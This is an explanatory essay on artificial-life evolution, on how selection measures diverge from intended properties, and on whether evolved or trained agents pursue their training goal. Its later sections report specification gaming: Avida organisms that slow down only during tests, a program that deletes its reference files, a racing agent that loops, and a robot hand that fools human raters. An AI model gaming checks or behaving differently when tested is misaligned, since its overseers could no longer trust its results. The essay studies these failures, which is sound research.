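Others had already questioned whether passing the test meant much. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models, the last of which showed unbounded activity. He found the result underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure. Channon's revised version of the test seems more reliable, since he reports that Stout and Spector tried to pass it with systems that were deliberately unlike life, and failed.

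Geb probably keeps producing innovations that last, but the counters measure how long a component persists, not what it does. Geb's networks have at most 20 neurons, so its agents cannot become arbitrarily clever however long the statistics keep rising. Channon returned to this limit in 2019, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*. Enlarging only the world or only the networks soon stopped increasing the agents' maximum complexity. When he enlarged both together, maximum complexity kept rising with no sign of a limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the size. Each doubling in size therefore adds the same amount of complexity, and a millionfold increase adds only about 20 times that amount.

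### A rising maximum without a drive

People who hope that evolution will produce intelligence if it runs for long enough often point to the history of life, which began with single cells and now includes humans. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that this history shows a rise in the complexity of the most complex organisms, but no general push towards complexity. The distinction comes from the palaeontologist Daniel McShea, who calls a trend driven if most lineages tend to change in the same direction, and passive if they don't.

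A passive trend can still produce large increases in complexity. Suppose a lineage starts at complexity 1, cannot go lower, and moves up or down by one step per generation with equal chances. On average, it is about 8 steps up after 100 generations and about 80 after 10,000. Among a thousand independent lineages, the highest would be around 330 after 10,000 generations, even though nothing favoured higher complexity, and the most common levels would still be near the bottom. If each step instead had a 60% chance of going up, the average lineage would reach about 2,000 in the same number of generations.

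Life on Earth looks much more like the unbiased case. Bacteria and other simple cells remain the most numerous and diverse organisms, and many lineages have become simpler. Dust mites have lost their stomachs, and cave fish have lost their eyes. Tumour cells from dogs and Tasmanian devils have become single-celled parasites that pass from one animal to another. Miconi accepts that selection has sometimes favoured complexity strongly, as in the growth of the human brain, but treats such instances as particular cases. Even arms races need not favour complexity, because a simple opponent often beats a complicated one by exploiting a single weakness, as Tierra's 27-instruction cheater did.

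Even a passive rise in complexity requires three conditions. Complex designs must be possible, and the search must not rule them out. The available changes that lead to successful designs at least as complex as the best so far must also always outnumber those that lead to rivals that would wipe out their parents. Miconi observes that this last condition often fails on computers, where evolution seems biased against growing complexity.

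In Tierra, one source of the bias toward simplicity is the time it takes to copy a long program. According to *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* (2006), when nothing offsets the extra time that longer programs take to copy, evolution reduces the ancestor to something extremely simple. An earlier experiment by the same researcher, Russell Standish, removed this penalty without favoring longer programs, and the programs grew longer but not more complex.

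A passive trend is a poor way to build AI. Simple programs would use most of the computing, and the few complex ones might be complex in ways unrelated to intelligence. A designer can instead create a driven trend by rewarding the desired ability, as Avida's researchers did for logic.

### Why evolution stops in these worlds

*Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) argues that simulations have failed because they leave out something fundamental. Researchers have defended both this explanation and the alternative, that the simulations are not detailed or extensive enough.

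Too little computing power was not the only obstacle to Tierra's evolution. Its longest run in 1991 executed 2.86 billion instructions. If every program were the ancestor's size, that would allow about 3.5 million births, or some 9,000 generations of 375 programs, far fewer generations than in the history of life. But the run took only about two days on Ray's larger machines, and one modern processor core, executing perhaps 50 million simulated instructions a second, would finish it in about a minute. Despite faster computers, Scientific American found that Tierra and its relatives still reached a plateau. Ray was certain that enlarging the original would not be enough by itself.

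Some apparent plateaus may not be real, however. Wiser and colleagues warn that projecting a limit from the early part of a run underestimates what evolution can still achieve. A quantity that grows with the logarithm of time gains as much between generations 10,000 and 100,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000, but someone who stopped watching at generation 20,000 would think it had nearly levelled off.

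**Small populations.** A population of a few hundred programs has little variety, and good variants easily die out by chance. Channon's results with larger versions of Geb support this explanation, but they also suggest that increasing the population does little unless the organisms also have room to grow. Because the gains are only logarithmic, each further gain takes much more computation.

Artificial life may stop evolving because its environments are too simple. In Tierra, programs can only copy themselves and exploit other copiers. In a 1994 article by the California Academy of Sciences, Ray said his main challenge was creating a sufficiently complex environment. He estimated that a single computer able to hold one would cost $300 million, so he turned to a network of donated machines. The clearest evidence that environments matter comes from Avida, where complex functions appeared only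 when the environment rewarded simpler ones.

*What if Eye...?*, a study by researchers at MIT and Lund University, also shows how strongly the task affects what evolves. Simulated animals that had to navigate a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, rather like an insect's compound eyes. Animals that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp, camera-like eyes. Lenses evolved because a small opening gives a sharp image but lets in little light, and a lens keeps the image sharp through a wider opening. Nobody specified these eyes, but people chose the tasks and included genes for optics in the genotype. The experiment helps explain why certain designs evolve, but it was not meant to show that new ones would keep appearing.

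Organisms are part of each other's environment, so as they evolve they should create new challenges for one another without a designer. This happened for a while in Tierra, but Bedau points out that the environments in the original and modified versions all become stable despite this coevolution. Network Tierra's environment varied from machine to machine as people used their computers, and the reported gain was one cell type.

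POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves the environment too. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. Evolution strategies improve each walker on its own course, while mutation creates new courses from those that walkers can manage. The program keeps a new course only if it is unlike earlier ones and neither too easy nor too hard. A walker can move to another course if it does better there than the walker already on it. POET solved courses that evolution strategies could not solve when applied to them directly, so learning to walk on one kind of ground had helped walkers learn to handle another.

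The original version described courses by a few numbers, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps, and in long runs the supply of new solvable courses levelled off. The team's 2020 version drew the ground with small neural networks like Picbreeder's, and it was still producing new courses when the run ended. This is good evidence that a limited environment can stop evolution and that a richer encoding can delay this. But every course was still a strip of ground for a walker to cross, so the novelty stayed within a kind of problem that people had chosen.

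A simulated world's fixed language may also keep new kinds of things from evolving. Selection may have no way to reach complex programs, even in a machine code like Tierra's, which can express any computation and which Ray therefore thought should allow any level of complexity.

The biochemist Stuart Kauffman makes a more radical objection in Scientific American. Living things keep finding new uses for old parts, as when feathers that had kept animals warm came to serve for flight. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a part in advance, so Kauffman concludes that open-ended evolution is beyond the reach of artificial life. His conclusion seems too strong, since evolution can find uses the programmer didn't foresee, as when Tierra's parasites found a new use for their neighbours' copying routine. But he does identify a real limit, because a simulated feather has only the properties its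 programmer included. It is therefore open to far fewer second uses than a real feather, which has weight, shape and colour whatever it first evolved for.

The programming language also affects whether self-copying programs arise on their own. Ray had to write his by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated world with about 130,000 random programs of 64 bytes each. They repeatedly joined two programs at random, ran the combined program, which could overwrite itself, and then split it back into two. They set no goal and gave no rewards. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over. Self-copying programs also arose in several other languages, but not in one very simple language whose shortest known self-copier was much longer than in the others.

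The result greatly weakens the idea that replicators need a designer. The main finding is that replicators take over, which doesn't settle whether novelty continues afterwards. Tierra started with a working replicator, which is what these runs produce when they succeed, and it still stopped producing novelty.

Core War has been used to test a different remedy, replacing random mutation. In this game, people write programs that try to crash one another in a shared memory. Ray doubted that such programs could evolve. Their language has ten instructions, or about 10¹¹ once all the possible addresses are counted, so nearly every random change is useless. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model write the changes. In each round, the search looked for a program that could beat all the earlier winners. The winners became steadily better against human-written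 programs that the search had never used.

So informed edits can make a brittle language evolvable, as they did for ordinary code. But across independent runs, the winners' behaviour became more alike, even though their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution. The arms race seems to lead towards one general-purpose way of fighting, which is useful for producing robust programs but not endless variety. The researchers chose the contest, and the model's knowledge of programming came from people.

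**No new levels of organisation.** Some of the largest advances in the history of life came when separate units combined into a larger one, as cells did in animals. Network Tierra aimed to produce this kind of change in software, and its single new cell type is weak evidence that it can happen. Bedau describes a simulation in which simple molecules joined into chains, and the chains gathered into tiny droplets with an inside and an outside. Nobody programmed the droplets directly, but they formed through the simulated physics, not through selection. They therefore show that new levels can arise, but not that evolution will go on to use them.

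None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence, and the remedies probably depend on one another. A bigger population helps little if organisms cannot grow, and a richer environment helps little if their language cannot express a response to it. Bedau thought researchers still lacked some insight into how evolution keeps creating new environments that require new adaptations.

### Searching for lifelike worlds

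Designers usually find good simulated worlds by trying rules and watching what happens. ASAL, which Kumar, researchers at the company Sakana AI and others introduced in 2024, replaces the human observer with a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions. It can search for a simulation that resembles a written description, a varied collection of simulations, or a single simulation that keeps changing. It measures this change by using the model to turn each image into a list of numbers and checking how far that list is from those of all earlier images in the run.

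One ASAL test covered all 262,144 rules of a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Some scored higher than Conway's for continuing novelty. ASAL also found new flocking patterns and self-organising cells in other kinds of simulation.

This makes exploring possible worlds much faster, but the model now determines which outcomes the search favors. A world scores well if its pictures keep changing in ways that a model trained on human images and captions can detect. A new development that the model cannot detect, such as a parasite that looks just like its host, would add nothing to the score. Noisy patterns might also fool the model, as they seem to have done in the rebuilt Picbreeder. The search evaluates each world over a limited number of steps, so a high-scoring world could stop changing soon afterwards.

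## The measure selected on and the property intended

Tierra evolved parasites that nobody had planned. Artificial-life researchers welcome such surprises, but a developer who evolves AI systems usually wants particular properties. One argument against the method is that evolution produces complex things, but not necessarily the ones the developer wants.

1. Selection responds only to the measure.
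2. Many designs do well on the measure, and some of them lack the intended property.
3. A strong search finds whichever of these designs is easiest to reach.
4. A high-scoring design may therefore lack the intended property, however complex it is.

Tommaso Toffoli made an early version of this case in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, arguing that genetic algorithms were superb for open-ended exploration but no better than their competitors at deliberate design. Cheetahs became fast because speed helped their ancestors leave more offspring, not because speed was a goal. If stealth or a different metabolism had led to more offspring, evolution would have produced a different animal, and people would admire that one instead. A breeder who insists on speed rules out most of these alternatives and may get no good design.

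Toffoli's other example is a camera. If the score depends only on whether a device takes pictures, almost every early candidate gets zero. To guide the search, the score has to reward a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box in a workable order, and anyone who can write such a score already knows a lot about designing cameras. This objection is weaker now that language models can supply engineering knowledge, as they do in AlphaEvolve. But Toffoli also observed that customers pay an engineer for a product that matches their stated needs, which a high score doesn't guarantee.

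### How selection changes a trait that nobody measures

Selection can change traits that the measure ignores. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in one generation. Let *z* be a candidate's value for the trait, *w* the number of places it fills in the next generation, and Δ*z* the difference between the average value of its offspring and its own. If *w̄* is the average of *w*, then

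change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* · Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, whatever the reason. The last term, where E is the average over all candidates, covers changes that arise during reproduction, such as mutations.

Suppose that room robots A and B each bump into the furniture 6 times a minute, C does so 4 times and D never does, for an average of 4. The program selects on metres covered, so A and B fill two places each and C and D fill none. If *w* is the number of places a robot fills and *z* is its bumps per minute, the average of *w* × *z* is (12 + 12 + 0 + 0)/4 = 6 and the covariance is 6 − 4 = 2. The average number of bumps therefore rises from 4 to 6, even though the program did not select for bumps, because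 robots that cover more floor also meet more furniture. Crossover then produces E, which never bumps into anything, and F, which does so 12 times a minute. E's decrease and F's increase cancel out, so the average stays at 6.

In the next round the two highest scorers are E and A. The covariance is now −3, and the average falls to 3 bumps. Selection on the same measure had earlier raised the average. It now lowers it because a robot that steers well covers more floor than one that keeps hitting chairs. Whether selection helps or harms an unmeasured property can therefore depend on which candidates are in the population.

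Animal breeders use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation, to predict the response of the trait they select on:

*R* = *h*² · *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's, *h*² is the heritability (the share of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring), and *R* is how far the offspring's average rises. If a breeder keeps the top fifth of a population that follows a bell curve, the parents are on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.49, the next generation's average is 0.49 × 1.40, or about 0.69, standard deviations higher than the last.

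A similar calculation shows the effect on a second trait. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives the response to selection as the intensity of selection times its accuracy times the genetic standard deviation. When a breeder judges animals by their own performance, the accuracy is *h*, the square root of the heritability. Here the intensity is 1.40 and *h* is 0.7, so the parents' genes for the selected trait are 1.40 × 0.7 = 0.98 genetic standard deviations above average.

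Suppose the second trait also has a heritability of 0.49, and the genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.3, meaning that genes that raise one tend to lower the other. The parents' genes for the second trait are then 0.98 × 0.3, or 0.29, genetic standard deviations below average. One genetic standard deviation is 0.7 of an ordinary one, so the full calculation is

1.40 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.21 standard deviations per generation.

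A loss of 0.2 standard deviations is easy to miss in one generation. If nothing else changed, ten generations would lower the second trait's average by about two standard deviations, to a point where only one in fifty of the original population scored lower. In practice the decline would probably slow as selection used up the genetic variation. With a correlation of +0.3, the second trait would improve by the same amount, even if no one measured it.

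Two traits can be genetically correlated because their genes overlap. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes a simulation in which organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. The researchers let secretion evolve while it reduced the organisms' fitness only slightly, then increased the penalty. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the experiment. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually also damaged something essential. A designer might use this effect by making a wanted property hard to separate from a measured one.

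### Designs that satisfy the measure

Digital evolution has produced many designs that score highly but lack the intended property. The table lists some that Lehman and colleagues collected from the researchers involved.

| Intended property | Measure | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some turning somersaults |
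| Sorting numbers | Whether the output is in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Repairing a faulty program | Closeness of its output to reference files | A program that deleted the reference files |
| Learning which objects are poisonous | Rewards and punishments for what an agent eats | Networks that ignored the objects and ate every second one, because food and poison always alternated |
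| Braking an aircraft gently | Low mechanical stress in a simulation | Forces so large that the computer recorded them as zero |
| A practical set of lenses | Optical performance | A system with one lens more than 20 metres thick |

Researchers could often correct the measure once they understood the problem. Karl Sims, who evolved the falling creatures, let each body settle before scoring it. The team studying poisonous objects presented them in random order.

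A correction can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The recorded jumps of some creatures improved almost tenfold, but these were long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

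These cases show that designs can satisfy a sensible-looking measure without having the intended property, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, and people were unlikely to submit searches that had worked as planned. Some of the surprises were also good. One search looked for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for each combination of the shares of time its feet spent on the ground. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk with all six shares at zero, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

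A search tends to find the design that is easiest to reach, but that design can also be a good one. When Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, they expected a well-known solution that steers with small corrections. Many of the robots instead spun their way to the light. They found that a huge range of genotypes produced spinning, while the expected solution needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part of the search space. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked better at high speeds and coped better with differences between individual robots.

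A loophole that is hard to find can still decide the result, as AdaEvolve's incomplete schedules could have. If a loophole turns up in 5% of runs and scores higher than any legitimate solution, a researcher who keeps the best of 40 runs has an 87% chance of choosing it.

### When the test becomes part of the solution

Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms in Avida withstand harmful mutations without letting them evolve to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved to behave differently during the test.

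The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs passed the test, then reproduced quickly in the main environment. Ofria made the test inputs as random as those outside, which slowed the rise in reproduction rates but didn't stop it. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and some organisms now performed them only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during its test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

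Ofria's rule removed mutants that replicated quickly in the test environment but spared those that did so only elsewhere. It therefore selected for organisms that replicated more slowly in the test than outside it, and no organism had to understand that it was being tested.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit shows that a design can have the intended property and still depend on the conditions of the test. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. Thompson evolved a population of 50 circuits, each with a genotype of 1,800 bits that set its wiring.

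Each test loaded a circuit onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to adjust this formula so that a plain wire from input to output scored zero, since the search otherwise got stuck on that useless circuit. An earlier score that recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold had failed because small improvements raised it too little.

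After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. Only 32 cells affected its behaviour, and some of these had no connected path to the output. They probably acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on neighbouring cells. The circuit worked over the 10°C temperature range that occurred during evolution, but became unreliable when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. The measure did not require a circuit to work on every chip of the same type, although an engineer would assume that it should.

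The evolved radio shows how rewarding partial success can create a loophole. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal, from ten transistors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation found no circuit to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

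With this help, 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating by themselves. The signals were steady enough to score well during each 2-millisecond test. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, or stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

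Rewarding intermediate steps made it possible to evolve the oscillator, as it did for complex logic functions in Avida, but circuits that would never become oscillators also earned rewards. Expanding what a search can find in this way can therefore weaken the designers' control over the result.

### Complexity that serves something else

Complex results can lack any useful function. When researchers began evolving computer programs, the programs kept growing until testing them became extremely slow. Much of the code was junk that could be removed without changing what the program did. Lehman and colleagues explain that the junk protected programs from mutation and crossover. If nine-tenths of a program is junk, nine out of ten random changes do no harm, so its offspring are more likely to work.

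The junk helped lineages survive but slowed further improvement, because most changes no longer had an effect. In another experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, but it fell to zero. This helped in the short term, since most mutations are harmful, but it prevented later adaptation.

Complexity is therefore poor evidence of the intended property, though some properties require it. No two-instruction program could play good chess, so a complicated program is at least a candidate. Complexity also makes it harder to check for the property. Thompson could identify which cells mattered but could only guess at how some of them influenced the rest.

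### Hens, foxes and enzymes

Animal breeders had encountered the same problem. They select hens for egg production, but a productive hen may harm its neighbours, since caged hens peck one another, sometimes fatally. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that over more than 20 years of selection in a commercial strain, egg production rose, but deaths from aggression and related behaviour also rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

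In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected on the performance of the whole cage. He housed each group of hens with the same father together and kept or rejected the group as a unit. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Average survival doubled and the daily laying rate rose by about a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

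The evidence that individual selection caused the original harm is less clear. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that individual selection from the same base population reduced survival. But Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, compared the group-selected birds with a commercial strain, whose ancestry may explain some of the difference.

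Muir and colleagues made a fairer comparison with quail. They selected for weight at 43 days, counting birds that died as weighing zero. They housed some quail with relatives and others with unrelated birds, always 16 to a cage, and otherwise treated them alike. Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection among birds housed with relatives, compared with 0.13 grams among those housed with unrelated birds. Mortality was also lower among birds housed with relatives, at 6.6% compared with 8.5%.

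The formulas that Ellen and colleagues give explain why housing matters so much. A quail's genes affect its own weight and, through competition, the weight of its 15 cage mates. In this flock, the effects on a bird's own weight had a variance of 24.6, and their covariance with the effect on each cage mate was −1.2. Birds with genes for fast growth therefore tended to hold others back. If cage mates are unrelated, the response to selection on a bird's own weight is proportional to

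24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6,

so competition cancels nearly three-quarters of the gain. A bird housed with half-siblings suffers if its family carries genes for harming neighbours, so its own weight also contains information about those genes. The corresponding figure is then about 61. After allowing for the wider spread of weights in related groups, the predicted response is about eight times as large. The actual experiment ranked birds in a more elaborate way, but its tenfold difference is close to this prediction.

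The side effects of selection can be helpful or harmful. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites a study in which selecting poultry for body weight at a young age reduced aggression. In pigs, selection for lean growth favoured animals that were more fearful and more prone to a stress disorder. A breeder usually has to measure such traits to learn which way they are changing.

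Breeders can also mistake an old trait for a side effect. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes according to how they reacted to people. After several decades, most of the foxes sought human contact. Some also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut attributed these traits to selection for tameness.

In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues questioned that explanation. The foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes for decades and white patches had appeared long before Belyaev's experiment. Existing traits can also become more common by chance in a small breeding population. The foxes are still strong evidence that people can breed for a behaviour they observe directly, but much weaker evidence that tameness brings a set of other traits with it.

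Biochemists who evolve useful proteins have a rule, which Lehman and colleagues quote as "you get what you select for". A common version is "you get what you screen for", because researchers screen thousands of variants with a quick test. Testing for the property they want often takes too long, so they test for a substitute. For example, a laboratory looking for an enzyme that breaks down a pollutant might test variants on a similar chemical that changes colour. The winning enzyme may then work well on that chemical and poorly on the pollutant.

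### More search for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao proved a theorem about what happens when an evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. In their worked example, the best probability of choosing the first of two actions is 0.6, and the badly adapted lineage starts at 0.4. If the evaluator's target is 0.5 instead, search and learning both move the lineage towards 0.5.

The theorem shows that the lineage improves by the evaluator's standard exactly as fast as it would with a correct target, but that its true regret, the growth it loses by not choosing the best probability, never disappears. In this example, the regret settles at about a quarter of its original level. The theorem also shows that producing more variants brings the lineage to 0.5 sooner but never to 0.6.

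The third part concerns the whole population. Natural selection in the model depends on actual offspring, not on the evaluator, so a rival lineage that already behaves correctly grows faster and eventually takes over. How long this takes depends on how wrong the target is. The table applies the formula for regret to three wrong targets, assuming one individual in 10,000 starts with the correct behaviour.

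| Evaluator's target (the best is 0.60) | Growth lost per generation | Generations until the correct lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5% | about 1,800 |
| 0.50 | 2% | about 460 |
| 0.30 | 17% | about 50 |

Small errors last longest because they put the misdirected lineage at little disadvantage. That disadvantage is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error makes the correction take about four times as long.

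This correction also depends on conditions that a developer may not meet. At least one system must already behave correctly, and its lineage must survive long enough to take over. If the developer deletes every system that the evaluator ranks poorly, no correct lineage will be left.

The model also defines the best behaviour as the one that produces the most growth. Real outcomes may not match what people want as closely. If the number of customers determines which AI systems spread, selection will correct errors that drive customers away, but it may favour flattery if customers enjoy it.

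### Whether evolution is to blame

Defenders of evolutionary search reply that gradient-based training exploits bad measures too. In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed repeatedly and never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher than human players.

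In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared selection with reinforcement learning. They took one large reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, treated its scores as the true ones, and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then either picked the answer that an imitation scored highest out of many, or used reinforcement learning to produce answers that the imitation scored more highly. With both methods, optimizing harder could widen the gap between the imitation's score and the true one, and the true score often rose at first and then fell.

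In the one direct comparison of evolution strategies with GRPO on a poor measure, it was GRPO that sometimes produced meaningless symbols. So there is little reason to think that evolution exploits measures more than other methods that learn only from a score do. The theorem on wrong targets also supports this, because in its model learning and search both move towards whatever the evaluator rewards.

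But this reply is consistent with the argument that evolution produces properties nobody chose, and extends it to any strong search that relies on an incomplete score. Developers can reduce the problem by supplying more information about what they want, such as written examples of good answers. Evolution could use these examples too, so the difference is in the measure rather than the search method.

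### Varied tests, several objectives and human judges

Varying the test makes it harder to exploit a coincidence. Presenting objects in random order stopped networks from simply eating every second one. For Thompson's circuit, natural changes in room temperature had the same effect. After the circuit was moved to another part of the chip, continued evolution restored perfect performance in only 100 generations. Before this further evolution, a different circuit in the final population had scored within 0.1% of perfect at the new location. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, but accepted that no set of tests could cover every combination.

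Varied tests protect only against the variations they include. Tech Briefs describes a logic gate that engineers evolved to work at 27°C. It gave false signals as the temperature rose towards 180°C, so they evolved another gate for 180°C. Ofria's random inputs were also not enough to stop organisms from passing the test by chance.

Adding an objective for a property can protect it. Peter Bentley evolved tables using separate rewards for having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. The search produced several kinds of working table, and Bentley's team built one that was still in use nearly two decades later.

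In the breeding example, such protection may only slightly reduce the gain in the first trait. Selecting the top fifth on that trait alone raised it by 0.69 standard deviations per generation and lowered the other by 0.21. If the breeder instead ranks animals by the first trait plus 0.3 times the second, and the environmental influences on the two traits are unrelated, the second trait stays level and the first still rises by 0.62. Under the same assumption, giving both traits equal weight raises each by about 0.37.

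A measure of group performance can also work with a modest weight. Muir and colleagues calculate from their estimates for quail that putting only 20% of the weight on the group would give nearly the best possible result. But these methods protect only what they include, so no weighting can hold the second trait constant if the breeder never measures it.

Human judges can recognise properties that nobody has written into a numerical score. Belyaev's team bred friendly foxes, and Picbreeder's visitors bred recognisable pictures. In another of Bentley's projects, a program evolved short pieces of dance music, selected for their resemblance to existing hits, and a musician chose which pieces to combine. Some of the finished tracks did well in clubs, where the dancers didn't know how the music had been made.

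However, people can only judge what they notice. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared short videos of a simulated robot hand to teach it to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look like it was holding the ball. The training was gradient-based, but a person using the same videos to choose which robots to breed could make the same mistake. A person watching Thompson's oscilloscope would also have approved the final circuit, because its output looked perfect until the temperature changed.

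## Whether evolved agents pursue what they were selected for

Even when a measure captures exactly what the designers want, the agents that score best may be pursuing something else. An agent pursues a result if it chooses its actions, or learns to choose them, based on whether they bring that result about. The room robot covers a lot of floor without pursuing anything. Its eight digits link sensor readings to wheel movements, and none of them represents distance.

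Suppose the designers now evolve a robot that learns. Its genotype specifies an inner reward, and in each new room the robot tries out movements and repeats those that earn the reward. The reward might be one point for every change in its sensor readings. In a furnished room where nothing else moves, the readings change only when the robot moves, so robots with this reward cover a lot of floor, and selection for distance travelled keeps them. In a room with a swinging door, the same robot could learn to park in front of the door. It would pursue its inherited reward as effectively as before but cover no floor.

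Natural selection only determines which animals leave offspring. An animal doesn't receive survival as a reward in the way it receives the taste of food. People often blur this distinction; TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, for example, treats survival as the ultimate reward.

### Sugar, sex and contraception

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky used the human sense of taste to argue that organisms act on the adaptations they inherited rather than pursue fitness itself. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. Taste buds are connected to circuits that make a person want more of whatever they have just eaten. Those circuits still work the same way now that sugar and fat are plentiful, so people eat ice cream even when it harms them. Overeating became a problem too recently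 for selection to have changed the circuits much.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides remarked that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherit and do not try to maximize their fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "godshatter" for the result in humans, a large collection of separate desires rather than a single desire for descendants. Contraception is the usual example. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but people now use contraception to satisfy that desire without having children.

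Hubinger and colleagues stated the general worry in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and this objective may differ from the one used in training. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also rely on the human case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves.
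2. It produced people who mostly do not aim at this.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. An AI trained for some goal will therefore probably aim at something else.

The claim about genes is true, but it makes selection sound steadier than it was. The traits that help genes spread depend on the surroundings. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, and pale ones did better again once the air cleared. An AI trained on a single unchanging score has a more consistent target than our ancestors had, which is some reason to expect that what it pursues will match its target more closely.

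Most people do not try to have as many descendants as they can. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, so contraception is less of a break with the past than it seems. Most people still want children and look after them, and selection favoured both. People mostly pursue what selection made them want, but in modern conditions doing so no longer leads them to have the most descendants they could.

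### Whether training resembles evolution

The third premise is the weakest. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that natural selection changes the genome, whereas gradient-based training changes a network's weights directly. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up.) Genes set up a brain's learning process and reward circuits, and a person then acquires values by learning, so the genome corresponds to an AI's training code and the connections in the brain correspond to the network's weights.

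Learning also runs much faster than evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Everything a person has learned is then lost, except for what culture passes on.

If this is right, prehistoric and modern people are separate systems that learned from scratch in different environments, rather than one system that learned in one environment and then misbehaved in another. A modern child likes ice cream because the child has eaten it and found it rewarding. Natural selection cannot withhold that reward during the child's lifetime, but a developer can withhold rewards from an AI. Pope concludes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He accepts that this may be hard, because the reward often comes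 from another trained network and nobody knows exactly which actions that network rewards.

Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have given them a desire for it. Human values, by contrast, appear throughout the text used to train language models.

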